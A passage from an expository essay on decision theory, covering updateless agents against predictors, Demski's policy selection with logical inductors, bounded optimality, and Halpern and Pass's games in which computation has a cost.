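The comparison with a rock is awkward for an updateless theorist, because a causal decision theorist says much the same about the original Newcomb's problem. The usual answer is that the contents of the box still depend on what the agent computes. In "Agent simulates predictor", the forecast still depends on which program the agent is, since replacing the agent's code with `quick` would change the forecast. But once the agent has simulated the predictor, the forecast no longer depends on the agent's output, as far as the agent can tell.

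Nesov's objection is stronger if the agent has to run the simulation. In another version, the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor, and can ignore the result if it does. A reader of Slepnev's suggested that the agent should decline to simulate and take one box. Slepnev replied that the challenge is to find a general theory that gives this answer without treating this problem as a special case. Such a theory has to give the agent a reason to stop thinking before it knows what further thought would reveal.

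An agent that plays many rounds might learn the reason from experience. Suppose the predictor tries to simulate the agent in each round, and leaves the box empty if the agent runs a program that needs too much computation to follow. The agent could learn that it finds the box full when it runs only programs that need little computation and takes one box. Experience helps less if the agent plays only once. It would have to practise on similar problems during its thinking time and notice that deciding early tends to give better results, while it still has time to decide early.

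### Losing to a player who can't simulate you

The same thing can happen without boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game by Slepnev in which a human plays an updateless agent that can fully simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

The human doesn't know how the agent works, only that it is a powerful predictor. If she writes any number *n* from 0 to 9, the agent will foresee it, and its best reply is 10 − *n*. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1. Writing 10 would be a mistake, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0. The paper calls it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

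*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the game to a small table by lowering the limit from 10 to 3. Leaving out 0 and 3, the dollar payoffs are as follows, with the human's first:

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Human writes 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The human can win even if the agent predicts imperfectly. If it forecasts her number correctly with probability *p* and replies with the best number against its forecast, she expects 2*p* dollars from writing 2 and exactly $1 from writing 1. So she should write 2 whenever *p* is above one half.

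A reader pointed out that the number game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who is certain that the other won't swerve does best to swerve, so someone playing against a perfect predictor can win by resolving to drive straight. Another reader observed that a rock on the accelerator would win too. The human in the number game has made no binding commitment, but being predictable has the same effect, because the agent knows that she won't write a lower number.

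Her advantage depends on how she reaches her number. Suppose a second human also writes 9, but only after a calculation too long for the agent to simulate. The agent has to guess, and if it writes 5, they both get nothing, even though the second human gives the same output as the first, who gets $9.

The agent could do better by refusing bad splits. It could write 5 if it foresees a number up to 5, and 10 otherwise, so that a greedy opponent gets nothing. An opponent who knows this policy will write 5. But if an opponent writes 9 regardless, the agent loses the $1 it would have got by accepting. If everyone writes 9 against an agent that accepts, accepting earns $1. If a fraction *q* of opponents adjust to the agent's policy and the rest always write 9, refusing earns 5*q* dollars on average, which is better than accepting if *q* is above one fifth.

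This policy makes sense only if the agent treats its forecast of the human's number as an input and chooses its reply to every possible forecast before making one. An agent that has already worked out that she will write 9 can only choose between $1 and nothing.

### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a way to treat the results of calculation as inputs. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if traders were betting on them in a market. The probabilities improve as the algorithm runs for longer. The agent uses it in three steps:

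1. It runs the inductor for a short time and gets a set of crude probabilities.
2. It uses these to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an act.
3. It runs the inductor for the rest of the available time and applies the policy to the results.

In "Agent simulates predictor", the predictor has less time than the agent but enough to reproduce the agent's first two steps. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast, but it expects the predictor to respond to that policy. The best policy is therefore to take one box predictably, whatever the later calculations show.

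The exact policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time. It then gets the million and, in almost 5% of cases, the extra $1,000, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, taking one box with probability *p* earns an average of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, so the agent should always take one box.

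Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because its results depend on when the agent chooses. An agent that chooses too early may rely on wildly inaccurate probabilities, while one that chooses too late may already know the fact it should have ignored. In one version of counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. The agent agrees to pay only if the digit is too hard to compute in the first step. Shortening that step would make the agent pay for easier digits too, but it would also make the agent rely on cruder probabilities, and the method gives no rule for how short the step should be.

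In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it already knows that it exists when it chooses its policy, it has no reason to plant any. It would have to choose before working out that it exists, but facts about itself are among the first things a designer might want to give it.

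The agent also has to live with the policy it chose when it knew least. A clever policy might consider what other policies would do and copy the better ones, but nothing guarantees that the agent will choose a clever one. And Demski expects the method to fail in a version of Troll Bridge where the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses as a random experiment. Delaying or hurrying the choice doesn't help, because as the agent gets more time in later rounds, the first step eventually becomes long enough to find the argument against crossing. (He gives only a sketch of the proof and says he hasn't checked it in detail.)

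Letting the agent decide case by case which results to ignore doesn't solve the problem. If the decision uses the results, the agent has already lost the advantage of not knowing them, and if it doesn't, the agent is still choosing in ignorance. According to a comment on Demski's post, people's intuitions about what to ignore should guide the choice. The agent could give up control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

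None of this requires an agent to avoid learning things. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents aren't afraid of information, because their way of choosing protects them from being harmed by it. This seems right for an agent whose policy is already in place and visible to the predictor. Such an agent can fully simulate the predictor, see that the box contains a million dollars, and still take only that box. It loses only if the predictor can't verify that it will ignore what it learns.

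On the more general question of what an agent is choosing, Demski argues that an agent inside the problem can go back to an early stage of its own reasoning and recover something like a world program that takes its strategy as an argument. But each stage gives a different program, and Demski sees no reason to call any of them the correct one.

### Programs that a machine can run

The difference between `quick` and `slow` came from the predictor's limits. The agent also has limits, which give it a reason to choose among programs even if nobody is predicting it.

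Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define rationality for an agent with a particular computer. They call a function from histories of observations to acts an agent function, which is a policy in the sense used here. Let V(*f*, E, U) be the expected utility of agent function *f* in environment E with utility function U. A perfectly rational agent would use the function with the highest V. But a machine M can run only certain programs. If L is the set of programs that M can run, and Agent(*l*, M) is the agent function that results when M runs program *l*, the agent should have the program

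*l** = argmax V(Agent(*l*, M), E, U),

where the maximum is over the programs in L. Russell and Subramanian call this program bounded optimal.

The restriction excludes nearly every policy even for small problems. Suppose M has room for programs of up to 1,000 bits and can therefore run fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs. If each input is ten bits long and each output is one bit, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, so M can carry out fewer than one in eight million of them.

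Time limits rule out more input-output functions. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and one program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds, while another reads 90% correctly in half a second. The more accurate program never finishes before the next letter arrives, so the faster one is better. On a computer four times as fast, with the same letters and correct addresses, the more accurate program takes three quarters of a second and becomes the better choice.

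In Russell and Subramanian's framework, an agent function gives an act at every moment. While the program is still calculating, the machine does nothing or continues what it was doing, and the environment carries on, so the function already includes any delay. An agent with limited time that tries to decide how long to think must also spend time on that decision, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by applying their standard to the finished program, including any part that manages its own thinking. The designer finds the best program, so the search takes none of the agent's time.

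Finding the best program is usually too hard even for the designer, so a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, can be used instead. A program meets this standard if, for some constant *k*, it does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine, once the problems are hard enough. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare the speed of algorithms.

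### When computation costs something

A calculation can have harmful effects even when the agent has time to run it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions an agent that might overheat and for which some acts require more computation than others. The paper asks whether a causal decision theorist could account for this with a model that represents her act as a single node and leaves out the transistors.

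Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015) extends game theory to cases where computation can affect a player's utility. In its machine games, each player chooses a program, which takes the player's private information as input and returns an act. A complexity function assigns the program and its run a number, which could represent running time, memory use or program size. Each player's utility depends on every player's private information, act and complexity. Unlike in program games, the programs don't read each other.

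In their first example, a single player receives a random odd *n*-bit number and has to say whether it is prime. She wins $2 if she is right and loses $1,000 if she is wrong, or she can decline to answer and receive $1. If we treat computation as free, she should always calculate the answer, however large the number. That seems like bad advice when the number is so large that she would have to buy a new computer to test it.

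Suppose that a good test costs *n*³ billionths of a dollar. A 500-bit number costs 12.5 cents to test, so she clears about $1.88. At 1,000 bits the test costs $1, which leaves her no better off than playing safe, and for somewhat larger numbers she should play safe. (For numbers above about 2,900 bits, primes are so rare that she would do better still by answering "not prime" without looking.)

Programs that compute the same function can also differ in how much computation they need. A program could test whether a 100-bit number is prime by trying every odd divisor up to its square root, which could take about 560 trillion divisions. A faster test takes about a million steps. Both always return the right answer, but only the faster one would be worth running for a dollar.

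Costs can also change what happens between players. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass give a win 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, then subtract 1 point for a program that always makes the same move and 2 points for a program that randomises. Now there is no equilibrium:

- Against any opponent, at least one fixed move does as well as any random mixture, and it costs a point less. So no player randomises in equilibrium.
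- If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning. That player would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

The argument works for any extra penalty on randomising, however small, if the three fixed moves carry equal penalties. John Nash proved that every ordinary game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but his proof assumes that players can randomise without penalty. Halpern and Pass show that equilibria are again guaranteed under similar conditions if randomising carries no penalty.

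In other games, deducting points for computation makes cooperation possible. Suppose that two players play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for CliqueBot, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If there is no deduction, reasoning back from the last round leads both players to defect in every round. Now suppose that both use tit for tat and each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, but a program needs memory to count rounds and loses points for using it. Defecting only in the last round would gain a player one point, which counts as 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003 points. If the deduction for a counter is larger than that, neither player wants one, and both cooperate to the end.

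### Counting running time as part of the output

Source code has mattered for three reasons so far. A predictor uses it to infer what the agent will do, it determines which policies a machine can carry out, and it determines how much computation the decision takes. Someone who thinks agents choose functions could try to accommodate all three by counting the running time as part of the output. `quick` would then return "one box after one step" and `slow` would return "one box after a billion steps", so they would no longer have the same policy.

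An agent could be choosing among functions even when its machine M is limited, as long as its list contains only those that some program on M can produce. Russell and Subramanian's V takes an agent function as its argument, so two programs that produce the same acts at the same times have the same value. We have to refer to programs to draw up the list, but after that the code makes no difference.

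The richer output is enough if computation affects the player's utility only through the time it takes, because that output includes both her act and how long she took. If her utility also depends on electricity or memory use, a theorist can add those. The charge for randomising in rock-paper-scissors is a little harder to accommodate. A policy that assigns probabilities to moves shows when a player's move is random, but a program could toss a coin, ignore the result and play rock. It would have the same policy as a program that simply plays rock, but a complexity function could still include a charge for the toss. A charge for the program's size is harder still, because size isn't something that happens when the program runs. A theorist could add the program's size and every step of its run to the output, but the result would hardly be an input-output function.

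Running time doesn't fully capture what a predictor can infer from code. Consider a third agent for the problem at the start of this section:

```python
def patient():
    for i in range(500000000):
        pass
    return "one box"
```

Suppose each pass through the loop in `patient` takes two steps, and we pad the program so that it takes exactly as long as `slow`. The two programs now have the same act and running time. But the loop in `patient` only counts, so a short proof by induction shows that it ends and that the program takes one box. The predictor fills the box for `patient` and leaves it empty for `slow`. V's agent functions record delays, but V still can't represent this problem, because the payoff differs between two programs with the same agent function. FairBot makes a similar distinction, since it cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate with it.

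A theorist could add the length of the shortest proof to the output, but no run of the program produces that number, which depends on the code and the predictor's axioms. She can still safely advise an agent to "take one box, and decide within a thousand steps." Any program that returns "one box" within about a thousand steps has a record short enough for this predictor to check, so an agent who follows the advice will get the million whatever her code looks like. The advice needlessly excludes `patient`, and it would have to change for a predictor who searches only shorter proofs.
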